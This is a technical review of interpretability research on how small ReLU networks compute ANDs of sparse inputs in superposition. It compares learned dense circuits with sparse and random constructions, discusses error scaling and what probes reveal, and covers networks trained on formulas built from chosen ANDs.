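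The same calculation gives much less support when applied to the sparse construction. With p = 0.2, the corrected readout with negative weights, and each neuron's weights shifted to average zero, the total is about 6,400, hardly more than for the learned circuit. Weight decay can explain why W has no zeros, but it probably doesn't explain why the neurons respond to absent inputs instead of pairs of present ones.

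The calculation offers a possible reason for the uneven split between positive and negative weights. Newgas lists the particular values as unexplained. For neurons that are active only when none of their negative inputs is on, the smallest possible sum of squares is proportional to 1/√(p³(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 3/4. The match with the observed 0.75 is encouraging, but it depends on the assumed bias of 0.05, and measured biases could easily undermine it.

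Dedicated neurons eliminate all the remaining error, even where they incur a larger weight decay penalty. Which solution has the lower total loss therefore depends on the strength of the weight decay, which the paper describes only as "some". If the decay is weak enough, dedicated neurons must have the lower total loss once there are enough of them. Training might still not reach that solution, because it starts from random weights that connect every neuron to every input. Getting to two inputs per neuron would mean removing 98% of those connections, while the shared circuit is useful from the beginning.

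Two simple experiments would distinguish these explanations. Training without weight decay would show whether the penalty is needed. Starting from a dedicated-neuron solution with weight decay on would show whether training moves away from it or whether the solution is stable but hard to find. Neither version of the work reports these experiments, a comparison of decay strengths, or repeated runs from different random starts. Newgas acknowledges that the settings tested were far from a full sweep.

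### Comments and later work

A commenter on *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* pointed to the dense random layer of Hänni and colleagues, whose weights come from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The person who replied agreed that the exact distribution probably makes little difference, but guessed that two-valued weights are somewhat more efficient because every neuron then contributes fully to every output, whereas some Gaussian weights are close to zero. The later paper acknowledges the dense construction in a footnote and reports that a network with a frozen random first layer develops a similar readout, which raises the question of how much the first layer has to learn.

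The forum version also describes an experiment, left out of the paper, that forced the weights to follow the two-valued pattern from the start, in the hope that a model with so few free parameters would train quickly. The constrained network converged more slowly than the unrestricted one. So the two-valued pattern may be a good final solution even if imposing it from the start doesn't make training easier.

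No replication seems to have been published as of October 2026. The code is public, but Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists no forks (copies made by other developers). Shi and colleagues discuss whether training finds the hand-built weights, but their trained examples are networks for absolute values, the compressed ReLU task and formulas made of chosen ANDs, and don't include Newgas's experiment. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't mention it in their related work either. They write that until very recently there were no toy models in which computation in superposition arose through training, and name a 2026 network by Gibson as the first exception. That network identifies which of its inputs are active and also learned a binary code. On the definition used here, there is a good case that Newgas's default network is an earlier example.

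The closest later result is from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, whose networks also learned two groups of input weights. Most of their weights were near zero, averaging −0.02, and the rest averaged 0.34, which looks much more like the sparse construction. The task, loss and data all differed from Newgas's, so the contrast has several possible causes. In their data, each input was on independently with a probability of 2%, and active inputs took values between −1 and 1. With such data, a neuron's bias couldn't have compensated for a shift in its weights (and these neurons had no bias), so the near-zero weights are a real feature of the solution. For the AND task, a comparable test would be to switch each input on independently and look for zeros in W.

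## Whether a random first layer does as well

In Newgas's trained networks, each neuron's positive and negative weights seem to be scattered over the inputs at random, so the first layer may not have learned much. If an untrained layer already makes every AND readable, nearly all the learning may have happened in the readout, and training may have done little to W beyond making its random weights more regular.

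### Every AND is readable from random weights

Hänni and colleagues prove that an untrained layer makes every AND readable if it is wide enough. They draw each entry of W independently from a normal distribution centred on 0 and set all the biases to 0. For a fixed s, a layer of about 1/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, then almost certainly allows a linear readout to compute the AND of every pair to within ε, so the error shrinks like 1/√d. They offer this as evidence that networks could come to represent many ANDs from an ordinary random start, but it also means that readable ANDs are not evidence that a layer has been trained.

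The readout for x1 and x2 depends only on the signs of each neuron's weights from those two inputs. A neuron gets a positive readout weight if the signs match and a negative one of the same size if they differ.

This isolates the pair because the neurons' contributions cancel on average when either input is off. If x2 is off, flipping the sign of a neuron's weight from x2 leaves its activation unchanged but reverses its readout weight. Both versions of the neuron are equally likely, so on average they add nothing to the output. The same argument works if x1 is off.

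With both inputs on, the contributions no longer cancel. Let a and b be the sizes of a neuron's weights from x1 and x2, and let z be what the other active inputs add to its sum. The two signs can combine in four equally likely ways, whose contributions add up to

ReLU(a + b + z) − ReLU(a − b + z) − ReLU(−a + b + z) + ReLU(−a − b + z)

The total is 0 if z is large enough to make all four sums positive, because the ReLU then changes nothing, or if z is negative enough to make all four sums negative. In between, the total is positive. For example, it is 2 when a = b = 1 and z = 0. This is the same combination of four classes used to read the AND from the learned dense circuit, with signs in place of the two learned weight values.

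A single random neuron gives very little information about the pair. With three inputs on and weights that have a standard deviation of 1, a true pair adds 0.17 per neuron on average, but each neuron's contribution has a standard deviation of 1.2. Averaging over 1,000 neurons reduces this standard deviation to 0.039. After rescaling so that true pairs average 1, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.23.

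Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take about 5,300 neurons, which is more than the 4,950 pairs of a hundred inputs. But the same number of neurons would give that error for a thousand inputs, which have 499,500 pairs. So the theorem describes a real saving, though with this readout the saving only begins above the sizes that Newgas trained.

More active inputs increase the error because they add noise to every neuron and make it rarer for z to be close enough to 0 for the neuron to help. Together these effects give an error of order s/√d. (The appendix of Hänni and colleagues has √(s/d), but it seems to lose a factor of √s when it rescales the readout.) Newgas estimates an error variance of order s²/d for the learned circuit, which also corresponds to an error of order s/√d.

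The rescaling also depends on how many inputs are on. For a true pair, a readout calibrated for three active inputs averages about 1.4 when no other inputs are on, and about 0.5 when ten inputs are on. The full proof therefore assumes that input vectors have nearly constant length, meaning that the number of active inputs is nearly constant. Hänni and colleagues add two layers to remove this assumption. Newgas's training data satisfies it because exactly s inputs are always on.

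### What training the first layer adds

As a control, Newgas froze the first layer at random values, trained only the readout, and plotted the readout weights as before. The pattern resembled the one in the fully trained networks. Newgas concedes that the dense circuit looks a lot like a random embedding of the inputs. He suggests his results could also be read as showing that a linear readout can recover any Boolean function of sparse Boolean features, with some error, if the features point in sufficiently random directions.

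The frozen-layer plot uses d = 10,000, about twice the number of pairs. This width suits random features because the readout can average over many neurons. A similar pattern of readout weights there doesn't establish that a frozen layer would do nearly as well as a trained one at d = 1,000 or d = 100, where neurons are scarce. Similar readout weights also don't imply a similar loss.

Newgas reports that two-valued weights achieve lower loss than other random weights, but only by a constant factor. He shows the comparison in a plot and does not state the size of the factor or the width at which it holds in the text.

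The difference may matter more than "only a constant factor" suggests. His loss falls like 1/√d for both kinds of layer, so halving it through better weights would help as much as quadrupling the number of neurons. That would be a large gain for a network whose difficulty is a shortage of neurons.

The table roughly estimates the factor at the default size by comparing a bell-curve layer with the idealised dense circuit (p = 0.75), both with 1,000 neurons and three inputs on. Both readouts average the neurons in each of the four classes and combine the averages with equal weights, which removes some of the noise in the theorem's readout.

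| First layer | Error, neither on | Error, one on | Error, both on | Root mean squared error, three cases equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve weights, zero bias | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Idealised dense circuit | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The dense circuit's loss is about 2.4 times lower, so the bell-curve layer would need between five and six times as many neurons to match it. Trained readouts would do better than these on both layers because they can also use the sizes of the weights. The gap could well be narrower with them, but it would be surprising if it vanished. When both inputs are on, classes B1, B2 and C, which make up 44% of the dense circuit's neurons, are all inactive and add no noise. In a zero-bias random layer, some neurons in every class are active, so all four classes add noise.

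A random layer with a good enough readout still counts as computing in superposition, because the definition doesn't depend on where the weights come from. The objection applies to the narrower claim that gradient descent found a circuit. The evidence so far supports a more modest claim, that training improved the distribution from which the weights seem to come.

### Why probes find XORs

The theorem makes probe results on language models harder to interpret. A probe is a linear readout that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they contain some property of the input. If random layers make every AND readable, a probe can succeed on functions that the network does not use.

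There may already be an example of this. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to refute the claim that language models make XORs of unrelated features readable, but ended up confirming it. He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained probes on the activations of the language model LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop of each statement.

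One of the probes had to detect whether exactly one of two things held: the statement began with "Alice:", or it contained a negation. It is hard to think of a reason for a model to compute that. Yet for every XOR he tried, Marks found a probe with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. (A commenter who tried a similar test on a different model got no further than 75%, which a probe can reach by computing OR, since OR and XOR agree in three of the four cases.)

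Marks considered whether such XORs might be readable by chance, but rejected the idea after a control in which he shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays. Hänni and colleagues still suggest that their theorem could explain his result.

The two positions may be compatible. Shuffling the whole model also scrambles the layers that compute whether a statement contains a negation or is true, so the later layers may have had no clean features to combine. The theorem assumes clean inputs and a single random layer. A control closer to the theorem would keep the trained layers up to some depth and randomise only the next one. One commenter passed vectors of 1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections. According to another commenter, this produced readable XORs, provided the inputs had some duplication.

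### Why the XOR direction needs larger weights

Probes often generalize much better than chance, even though readable XORs should make this difficult. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for x1 on data in which x2 is always off. On that data x1 and the XOR of x1 and x2 are identical, so the probe can't distinguish them, but once x2 is on they always differ. Marks points out that if both directions were equally prominent, a probe would learn an even mixture of them and do no better than chance on data where x2 is on. His own truth probe, trained on the "Alice:" statements, worked fine on the "Bob:" ones, though transfer from plain statements to negated ones was worse.

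Newgas's explanation is that XOR takes larger readout weights. In the dense circuit, class A neurons have the positive weight from both inputs, B1 only from x1, B2 only from x2 and C from neither. With his representative values, the readouts are

x1 = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

XOR = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

(Newgas prints the first formula with B1 and B2 swapped, which gives x2.) The XOR formula puts its largest coefficient on class C, the smallest class, and doesn't use class A, the largest. If p = 0.75 and each class's coefficient is divided evenly among its neurons, the readout weight vector for XOR is about 3.5 times as long as the one for x1. A training method that penalises large weights will therefore favour x1. Newgas adds that penalising the weights' absolute values instead of their squares could reverse this preference for some values of p.

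The idealised circuit allows a more direct check. For p = 0.75 with exactly three inputs on, we can fit a probe by choosing the smallest readout weights that give the right average for x1 while x2 is always off. When x2 is switched on, its output still averages 0 if x1 is off and 1 if x1 is on, so the probe generalises correctly even though x2 was never on during fitting.

The preference also appears when the weights are normally distributed rather than two-valued. Switching on x1 shifts a neuron's sum by the same amount whatever else is on, and on average half of that shift gets through the ReLU. An AND produces a signal only in neurons whose sum is near 0. XOR equals x1 + x2 minus twice the AND, so its readout has to amplify that weak signal. When three inputs are on, the weight vector for XOR is about five times as long as the one for x1. With more inputs on, the signal weakens and the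 difference grows.

This account agrees with what Marks saw in LLaMA. When he ranked the directions in the activations by how much the data varied along them, negation showed up in the first direction, "Alice:" in the third, and their XOR only from the sixth onward. His result doesn't prove the account, since a model that had learned to compute XORs but stored them weakly would look the same.

### Readable functions and used functions

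A function is readable if some linear map recovers it from a layer's activations, but the network uses it only if later computation depends on it. Marks distinguishes the two and remarks that he would normally say a model "represents" a feature only if the model uses it. By the theorem, a wide random layer with no readout attached makes every AND readable, even though the network uses none of them.

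Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe may be weak evidence that a model uses a concept, and they extend the warning to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from activations without labels. A survey by Shi and colleagues cites a 2026 comparison that lends some support to this extension. Sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The survey grades claims about features on six levels, with a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.

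In the AND experiments, the network uses the ANDs in one sense, because they are its outputs, but its large trained readout works much like 10,000 probes trained side by side. That readout is a fair model of later layers that need a large share of the possible ANDs, which is the case Newgas has in mind, but a poor model of a network that needs a few dozen particular ANDs and has a next layer of ordinary size.

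### Experiments that would separate the two readings

A random first layer is most useful when the readout is very large and can be chosen freely. If a network with 1,000 neurons has to output only 500 chosen ANDs, dedicated neurons can compute them exactly, while a random layer divides its capacity among all 4,950 pairs of inputs and leaves an error of order s/√d. If the readout is fixed in advance, a random first layer bears no relation to it, so any success has to come from training W. The readout in the compressed ReLU task is already somewhat restricted, since it is no larger than the first layer, and a random layer would not contain the codewords that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found there.

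A shuffling test on the universal AND task would be informative and need little compute. One would shuffle each neuron's weights among the inputs of a trained network, leave its bias unchanged, and retrain only the readout. This keeps the two weight values and the share of inputs that get each, but destroys any coordination between neurons. If the loss returns to its original level, training has learned a good distribution of weights but not which input should get which weight. If the loss stays higher, the neurons' sets of inputs fit together better than random sets do, which would be much stronger evidence of a learned circuit. The first outcome seems more likely because the assignments look so random.

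The test would need to include an ordinary frozen layer for comparison at every width, especially well below 4,950 neurons, with several random starts for each. It should also record the largest errors along with the average, because squared error can miss differences between first layers on some tasks.

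## How error changes with sparsity and width

Newgas estimates that the error variance of the learned circuit is of order s²/d, and uses this to explain why training produces the learned circuit rather than the sparse construction. The estimate is fairly accurate, but the explanation fails for networks of the size he trained.

### Where s²/d comes from

For a given pair x1 and x2, the other active inputs, roughly s of them, each add a weight to a neuron's sum. In both circuits this weight is u with probability p and l otherwise, so the variance of this interference is s·p(1 − p)(u − l)². The ReLU's effect on the variance is hard to calculate. Newgas assumes that the ReLU multiplies it by the same constant β in both circuits.

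In the sparse construction, u is 1, l is 0, and the readout averages the dp² neurons in the pair's codeword. Averaging divides the variance by their number:

sparse: β·s·p(1 − p)/(dp²) = β·s(1 − p)/(dp)

The dense circuit uses all d neurons, through the combination A + C − B1 − B2. As in a random layer, more active inputs leave fewer neurons with a sum near the ReLU's bend, so the signal shrinks like 1/√s and the readout weights have to grow like √s to compensate. Newgas puts the total weight on each class at about 4√s. Squaring the weights brings in a second factor of s, and with his representative values (0.1 and −0.25) the sum over the four classes simplifies to

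dense: 1.96·β·s²/(p(1 − p)d)

In the dense circuit, p is a constant near 0.75, so the variance is of order s²/d. For the sparse construction, Newgas substitutes p = log² m/√d, from the proof by Hänni and colleagues, and gets a variance of order s/(√d log² m). The dense circuit therefore has lower variance when s is below about √d/log² m.

His intuition is that a larger p makes each neuron noisier but gives the readout many more neurons to average. The proof required bounding the interference, which is easiest when each neuron has little of it.

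### The estimate at the sizes trained

For m = 100 and d = 1,000, the recipe gives p = 0.67 and the condition becomes s < 1.5. The experiments used s = 3, so by this argument the sparse construction should have outperformed the dense one. For s = 3, the condition first holds at around 4,050 neurons. Below 450 neurons, the recipe gives a probability greater than 1. Yet Newgas found the same kind of dense circuit at almost every width.

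Keeping the constants makes the comparison worse. At d = 1,000 and s = 3, the dense formula gives a variance of 0.094β, while the sparse formula gives 0.0015β with p = 0.67 and 0.012β with the more sensible p = 0.2.

As Shi and colleagues point out, the argument is stronger in the theorem's setting, where s is fixed. There, d grows fast enough with m that the condition eventually holds. But an advantage that appears only at large sizes can't explain what a network with 1,000 neurons learned.

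### The average interference

The formulas cover only the variance, but the sparse construction also has a systematic error. When only one input of the pair is on, the readout averages (s − 1)p instead of 0. If p follows the recipe and m is 100, the square of this average exceeds the variance unless d is in the hundreds of millions.

The learned weights average roughly zero within each neuron, so the other active inputs push its sum up about as much as down. This seems to explain only part of why training prefers such weights, because when exactly three inputs are always on, the average push is constant and the bias can cancel it. Zero-average weights should matter more when the number of active inputs varies, since the average push then varies too and a single bias can't always cancel it.

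Negative readout weights can also remove the average error from the sparse construction. One such readout is A + C − B1 − B2, where A is the codeword. The table compares the circuits for d = 1,000 and s = 3, using errors calculated for idealised versions. Each readout weights all neurons in a class equally.

| First layer and readout | Error, neither on | Error, one on | Error, both on | Root mean squared error, three cases equal |
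|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse (p = 0.2), codeword only, shifted and rescaled | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Sparse (p = 0.2), all four classes | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Learned dense circuit (p = 0.75), all four classes | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In the first row, about 80% of the squared error comes from the averages. Once the readout corrects them, the dense circuit still has half the squared error of the sparse one, so the sparse circuit would need about twice as many neurons to match it. Changing p hardly reduces the sparse circuit's error, which is nearly flat for p between 0.15 and 0.3.

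The remaining gap comes from the few neurons with the largest readout weights. In the learned circuit, these are the class C neurons, which output zero whenever x1 or x2 is on. In the sparse construction, they are the codeword neurons, which are active when both inputs are on and often when only one is. While they are active, their activations vary with the other inputs.

When neither input is on, the sparse circuit has the lower error, so the dense circuit's advantage depends on a loss that weights the three cases equally. Newgas is probably right that the dense circuit has lower error in his setup, but for a different reason than the one he gives, and by a modest factor.

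Newgas's exponents also hold in a more exact calculation. If p is tuned separately for each s, the idealised dense circuit has a mean squared error of about 4.8/d for s = 3 and 52/d for s = 10, an 11-fold increase that is consistent with s² scaling. The best p rises from about 0.65 to 0.86, so neurons should have fewer negative weights when more inputs are on. The sparse construction also reaches order s²/d if p is near 1/s and the readout uses all four classes. The exponents in his comparison differ because of the p used in the proof.

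### What the sweeps recorded

Newgas plotted the loss against d at different values of s, but neither version of the work gives the loss values in its text or fits a curve to them. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* lists as open questions whether the loss follows the variance formula and how sparsity trades off against the number of neurons. The published charts therefore neither confirm nor rule out the s²/d prediction.

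He also computed the score for two-valued weights over a range of d and s, and takes the results as evidence that the dense circuit appears at reasonable levels of sparsity. But even untrained weights drawn from a bell curve would score about 0.83, and the sparse construction would score a perfect 1 because its weights are also two-valued. Distinguishing the two circuits therefore requires the plots of readout weights as well as the score.

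At m = 100, the behaviour begins to change at s = 10, particularly when d is no larger than m. In this range, some networks output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, while others keep W near its starting values and rely entirely on the readout. Newgas doesn't say which settings led to which outcome. Without repeated runs, it isn't clear whether the outcome is determined by s and d or by the random initialisation.

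One plot shows a network far beyond this point, with s = 50 and d = 100. Its input weights are spread more evenly instead of falling into two clusters, and the paper describes class C as missing. The forum version instead says that no neuron with negative weights from both inputs has a positive readout weight. An AND readout gives class C positive weights to make up for B1 and B2 subtracting too much. A readout for the sum x1 + x2 would instead have the same signs as the input weights, positive for class A and negative for class C. The forum version's description therefore suggests that the network may be adding its inputs instead of computing AND, though Newgas doesn't report the network's outputs.

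### Why adding the inputs takes over

AND equals half the sum of the inputs, minus 1/4, plus a correction of 1/4 when the inputs agree and −1/4 when they differ. The linear part alone has a mean squared error of 1/16. Only the correction needs the ReLUs, and it arrives with noise of some variance V. A readout that minimises squared error multiplies the noisy correction by

g = 1/(1 + 16V)

and g is also the share of the linear rule's squared error that the correction removes. With little noise, g is close to 1 and the network computes AND. With a lot of noise, the best readout nearly ignores the correction.

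The next table estimates V from the idealised dense circuit, with p tuned for each s. The estimates assume that the network can read the sum of the two inputs without noise, which is optimistic when there are few neurons.

| Inputs on (s) | g at d = 100 | g at d = 1,000 | g at d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 93% | 99% |
| 10 | 11% | 54% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4% | 32% |

These numbers fit what Newgas saw. With ten inputs on and d no larger than m, computing AND properly lowers the squared error by about a tenth at best. Weight decay could easily cancel a gain this small, since the correction requires large readout weights. The gain from training W is smaller still, because a random first layer already provides some of the correction, which may be why W never changed in some networks.

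The calculation also predicts a gradual change, in which networks with d = 1,000 and s = 10 mix addition and AND about equally. Measuring the average output for the three kinds of pair would test this. (The factor 0.4 is a small puzzle. Half the sum minus 1/4 does slightly better, so weight decay may have kept the readout's constants near 0.)

The estimate suggests that the claim of success "at extremely low values of d" is too strong. With s = 3 and 20 neurons, g is only 21%, and 20 neurons can't represent a hundred inputs without interference. The weights may well show the same pattern at that width, but the outputs can't be very accurate.

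A storage task shows a similar scaling but a different way of failing. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained networks to compress m = 10,000 sparse inputs into d numbers and reconstruct them through ReLUs. They varied d and the average number of active inputs, s, which has not yet been done for the AND task. For wide enough networks, the loss grew roughly as s²/d. Below a critical width of order s log(m/s), it grew in proportion to s and depended only weakly on d.

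The narrow networks stored some inputs well and dropped the others, even though all inputs were equally common and important. As d increased, the share of inputs stored rose continuously to 100%. Newgas reports no such split in networks with many active inputs. A likely reason is that in the AND task, adding the inputs removes most of the weighted squared error on every pair at once, so a network gains little by computing a few pairs perfectly and ignoring the rest. A network trained to store inputs has no comparable way to reduce the error on those it drops.

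### Average error and wrong outputs

In the forum version of the work, Newgas asks, "Is RMS a realistic way to score this?" Root mean squared (RMS) error probably isn't realistic if a later layer has to determine which ANDs are true. Suppose we round the outputs of the idealised dense circuit (p = 0.75, s = 3) at 1/2. With 1,000 neurons, the RMS error is 0.07, and a normal approximation gives about 0.016 wrong outputs per input vector. With 500 neurons, the RMS error rises by about 40%, to 0.10, but the number of wrong outputs rises about 200-fold, to about 3.4. Nearly all of these are false positives, so they outnumber the three true pairs.

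Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* that keeping the expected number of wrong outputs small can require a different width from getting all outputs right with high probability. In their model, each input has a random direction, and the layer stores the sum of the active directions as a vector of d numbers. Each AND has its own threshold unit, which adds the readings of its two inputs and compares the total with a bias. Without noise, the total is 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious bias is 3/2.

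The widths below hold when s and m both grow, with log s much smaller than log m.

| Standard | Width with bias 3/2 | Width with the best bias |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong outputs goes to 0 | 16 s log m | 4 s log m |
| Probability that every output is right goes to 1 | 8 s log m | 2 s log m |

The expected number of errors and the probability of a perfect result are different standards because ANDs share readings. If one active input has an unusually high reading, its pairs with many inactive inputs can all come out true. This is rare, but it causes so many errors at once that it accounts for most of the expected errors. For the probability of a perfect result, it is only one failure.

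In an extreme simulation with 1,024 active inputs out of 1,024⁶⁴, every output was correct in all 4,096 random draws, although the calculated expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The simulation samples only the extreme readings, so it does not need to build the inputs. The choice of bias can matter even more than the standard used to judge error. With 1,024⁴ inputs and the same width for both biases, a tuned bias made every output correct in 3,984 of 4,096 draws, while a bias of 3/2 did so in only 2.

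These constants don't carry over to Newgas's networks. Li and colleagues give every AND its own nonlinear unit, so their d measures storage and neurons aren't scarce. They also let s grow, whereas Newgas mostly used s = 3. But his networks also share neurons among pairs, so their errors probably come in clusters too, and an average loss doesn't show whether they do.

Both standards in the table concern random inputs. Hänni and colleagues use a stricter standard that requires small errors on every allowed input. For the bias of 3/2, Li and colleagues show that getting every output right on every allowed input takes a width of order s² log m instead of s log m, because some sets of active inputs interfere strongly with a particular pair.

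At Newgas's default size, a single machine could check each of these standards by running a trained network on all 161,700 possible input vectors and recording each pair's false positives, missed ANDs and largest error. Neither version of his work reports these results.

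## Networks trained on formulas made of chosen ANDs

In Newgas's networks, every AND has its own row in the readout, so the same neuron can raise the output for one AND and lower it for another. A network with a single output has only one readout weight per neuron, so a neuron that raises the output for one AND raises it for every AND it responds to. The first layer, W, therefore has to separate the ANDs, and a random W should be of little use.

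Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks of this kind to see whether training finds something like Adler and Shavit's 2024 construction, in which both inputs of an AND connect to the same set of neurons. They concluded that it does, and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* now cites the result as a sign that its method emerges under ordinary gradient descent. The networks did learn shared codewords, but the ones that performed well had at least about as many neurons as ANDs.

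### Eight ANDs on sixteen neurons

The first network has 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output. Its target is a formula that is true if both inputs in at least one of eight chosen pairs are on. Each AND in such a formula is called a clause.

Adler and colleagues interpreted the network mainly by the signs of its weights and biases rather than their sizes. For the clause x3 ∧ x11, they found positive weights from both inputs on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, all of which have negative biases. The columns of W for x3 and x11 therefore match on these six neurons, as the hand-built design requires. Each neuron computes a soft version of ReLU(x3 + x11 − 1), with a threshold that depends on the learned weights and need not be exactly 1.

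One clause is weak evidence because random signs could produce the same pattern. If each sign were set by a coin flip, an average of two of the sixteen neurons would have positive weights from both inputs and a positive readout weight. A given pair would have six or more such neurons about 1% of the time, and at least one of eight pairs would about 8% of the time. Adler and colleagues provide stronger evidence by counting these patterns across many networks and finding them much more often than random weights would produce.

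Other neurons have negative readout weights, and Adler and colleagues call them negative witnesses. Such a neuron has a positive weight from one input of a pair and a negative weight from the other, so it activates when the first is on and the second is off, which lowers the output.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the clauses include x1 ∧ x2 and x4 ∧ x5, and one neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x4 + x5 − 1). It correctly outputs 1 when only x1 and x2 are on, but it also outputs 1 when only x1 and x4 are on, where the output should be 0. A second neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2 + x4 − x5), which is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Subtracting half of the second neuron's output from the first's gives the correct value in both cases. Other mismatched pairs need neurons with different arrangements of signs.

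Classes B1 and B2 play the same role in Newgas's dense circuit. The shortcut in the athlete network also used opposite signs, but it could rely on mismatches alone because each example contained only one pair of names. In these formulas, one true clause makes the whole formula true no matter how many unmatched inputs are on, so the network also needs neurons that respond to true pairs.

Adler and colleagues found similar codes for formulas with negated inputs, formulas made only of ORs, and a one-dimensional imitation of a vision task. In another case, which they call counterintuitive, the network converted an AND of ORs, such as (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x4 ∨ x5), into an OR of ANDs by applying De Morgan's law twice. The formula is false exactly when both inputs in some bracket are off. A network can detect this with neurons that have negative weights and a positive bias, and these neurons can then lower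 the output. Newgas's learned neurons also respond to absent inputs, so this kind of neuron is not unique to the universal AND task.

### Sharing without a shortage

The sixteen-neuron network could have computed the formula exactly without sharing neurons, using one for each of the eight clauses and leaving eight unused. Adler and colleagues conjecture that training ends in a solution with shared neurons because the loss has far more minima of that kind than minima with dedicated neurons.

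There are 8¹⁶, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁴, ways to assign each of the 16 neurons to one of the 8 clauses. There are about 2 × 10³¹ ways to give each clause a codeword of any six neurons. Many of these arrangements will not be minima, though, and gradient descent isn't equally likely to reach every minimum. Supporting the conjecture would require evidence about which solutions training can reach from ordinary starting weights.

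Later work by the same three researchers and several colleagues provides more numbers. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained networks on formulas whose clauses have four inputs each, with every input in exactly one clause. They measured overlap between features with a quantity called capacity. For input i, with w_i as its column in W, it is

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

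A column's capacity is 1 if the column is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as overlap grows. If every clause had its own neurons, columns from different clauses would not overlap, and the capacities would add up to at least the number of clauses.

With three clauses and eight neurons, the average total was 1.9, so the clauses shared neurons even though five of the eight could have gone unused. With eight clauses, the total was 3.9, about half of what dedicated neurons would give. These networks trained for at most 50 passes over the data, so some of the overlap could be left over from the random initialization.

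In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, sharing was harmful. Eight neurons trained on eight clauses reached a test accuracy of 78.7%, with clear codes for only four of the clauses. The network trained for 1,000 passes over the data before the point at which they split other copies of it, and for another 1,000 after, so short training was not the cause.

This network could solve the task exactly. In these data, inputs that are on have values between 3 and 3.5, and those that are off have values between 0 and 0.5. The four inputs of a true clause therefore add up to at least 12, and those of a false clause to at most 11. A neuron with weight 1 from each of the four inputs and a bias of −11 separates the two cases, and eight such neurons solve the task.

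The weight penalties can't explain why training didn't find this solution. A scaled version of it would incur a penalty of about 0.02, far less than the loss of about 0.48 for a network that recognised four of the eight clauses perfectly and gave every other example the same, best-fitting probability of being true. Half the examples are true, and each true example contains one randomly chosen clause, so that network's accuracy would be about 75%. The observed accuracy was close to this, at 78.7%, so the trained network may have come close to dropping half its clauses, although it had a neuron for each. Measuring accuracy separately for each clause would show whether it lost the other four.

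Kong and colleagues then divided every neuron in two, giving each half a share of the original inputs and keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept the inputs of each clause together, compared with 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

They attribute the improvement to reduced interference between clauses. The original eight neurons could already represent the exact solution, so most of the benefit probably came from making that solution easier to find. A plausible reason, given in their appendix, is that a neuron that takes input from several clauses receives conflicting updates during training, and removing connections removes some of these conflicts.

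The result for random division also suggests that a network can detect a clause even when no single neuron reads all four of its inputs. With eight neurons divided at random among the eight clauses, about three clauses would on average have no such neuron. If the network ignored these clauses, its accuracy would be about 80%. Its actual accuracy of 88.7% may mean that several neurons each detected part of a clause, although the division could by chance have left only two clauses without such a neuron.

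### Where the codes run out

To find out how many clauses a network can handle, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The formulas had between 2 and 64 clauses of four inputs each, with ten formulas for each setting. The networks began to make errors on the training data when the number of clauses roughly equaled the number of neurons.

Their explanation is that W runs out of room for codes. A coding neuron for a clause needs positive weights from all four of its inputs and a positive readout weight. They estimate the number of coding neurons available for each clause as

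(neurons × inputs) / (16 × clauses)

Counting weights gives the factor of 16. If half the neurons have positive readout weights, and half the input weights of those neurons are positive, a quarter of the entries in W can be used for codes. Each coding neuron uses four of these entries, so the estimated number of coding neurons per clause is the number of entries in W divided by 4 × 4 × the number of clauses. With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, the estimate is 1,024/512, or two neurons per clause.

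The table shows the formula's results for their three widths. The last column gives the number expected if each weight were equally likely to be positive or negative. In that case, about one neuron in 32 would have four positive input weights and a positive readout weight.

| Neurons | 8 clauses | 16 clauses | 32 clauses | 64 clauses | Coin-flip signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
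| 32 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

At each width, the estimate is two neurons per clause when there are as many clauses as neurons, which is about where the errors begin. The estimate therefore fits the observations if a clause needs roughly two coding neurons. At 64 clauses, the estimate is no higher than random signs would give.

The estimate isn't a strict limit. With 32 inputs and more than eight clauses of four inputs, some clauses must share inputs, so a single positive weight can belong to several codes, but the estimate counts it only once. The estimate also doesn't show whether a code still works when other inputs interfere with it.

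A formula network with 32 inputs and 32 neurons has just 1,089 parameters, but that doesn't seem to be the constraint. Specifying which 32 of the 35,960 possible clauses a formula contains takes only about 370 bits, or about a third of a bit per parameter. The weights could hold that much information, but it is harder to arrange it so that one layer of ReLUs can use it.

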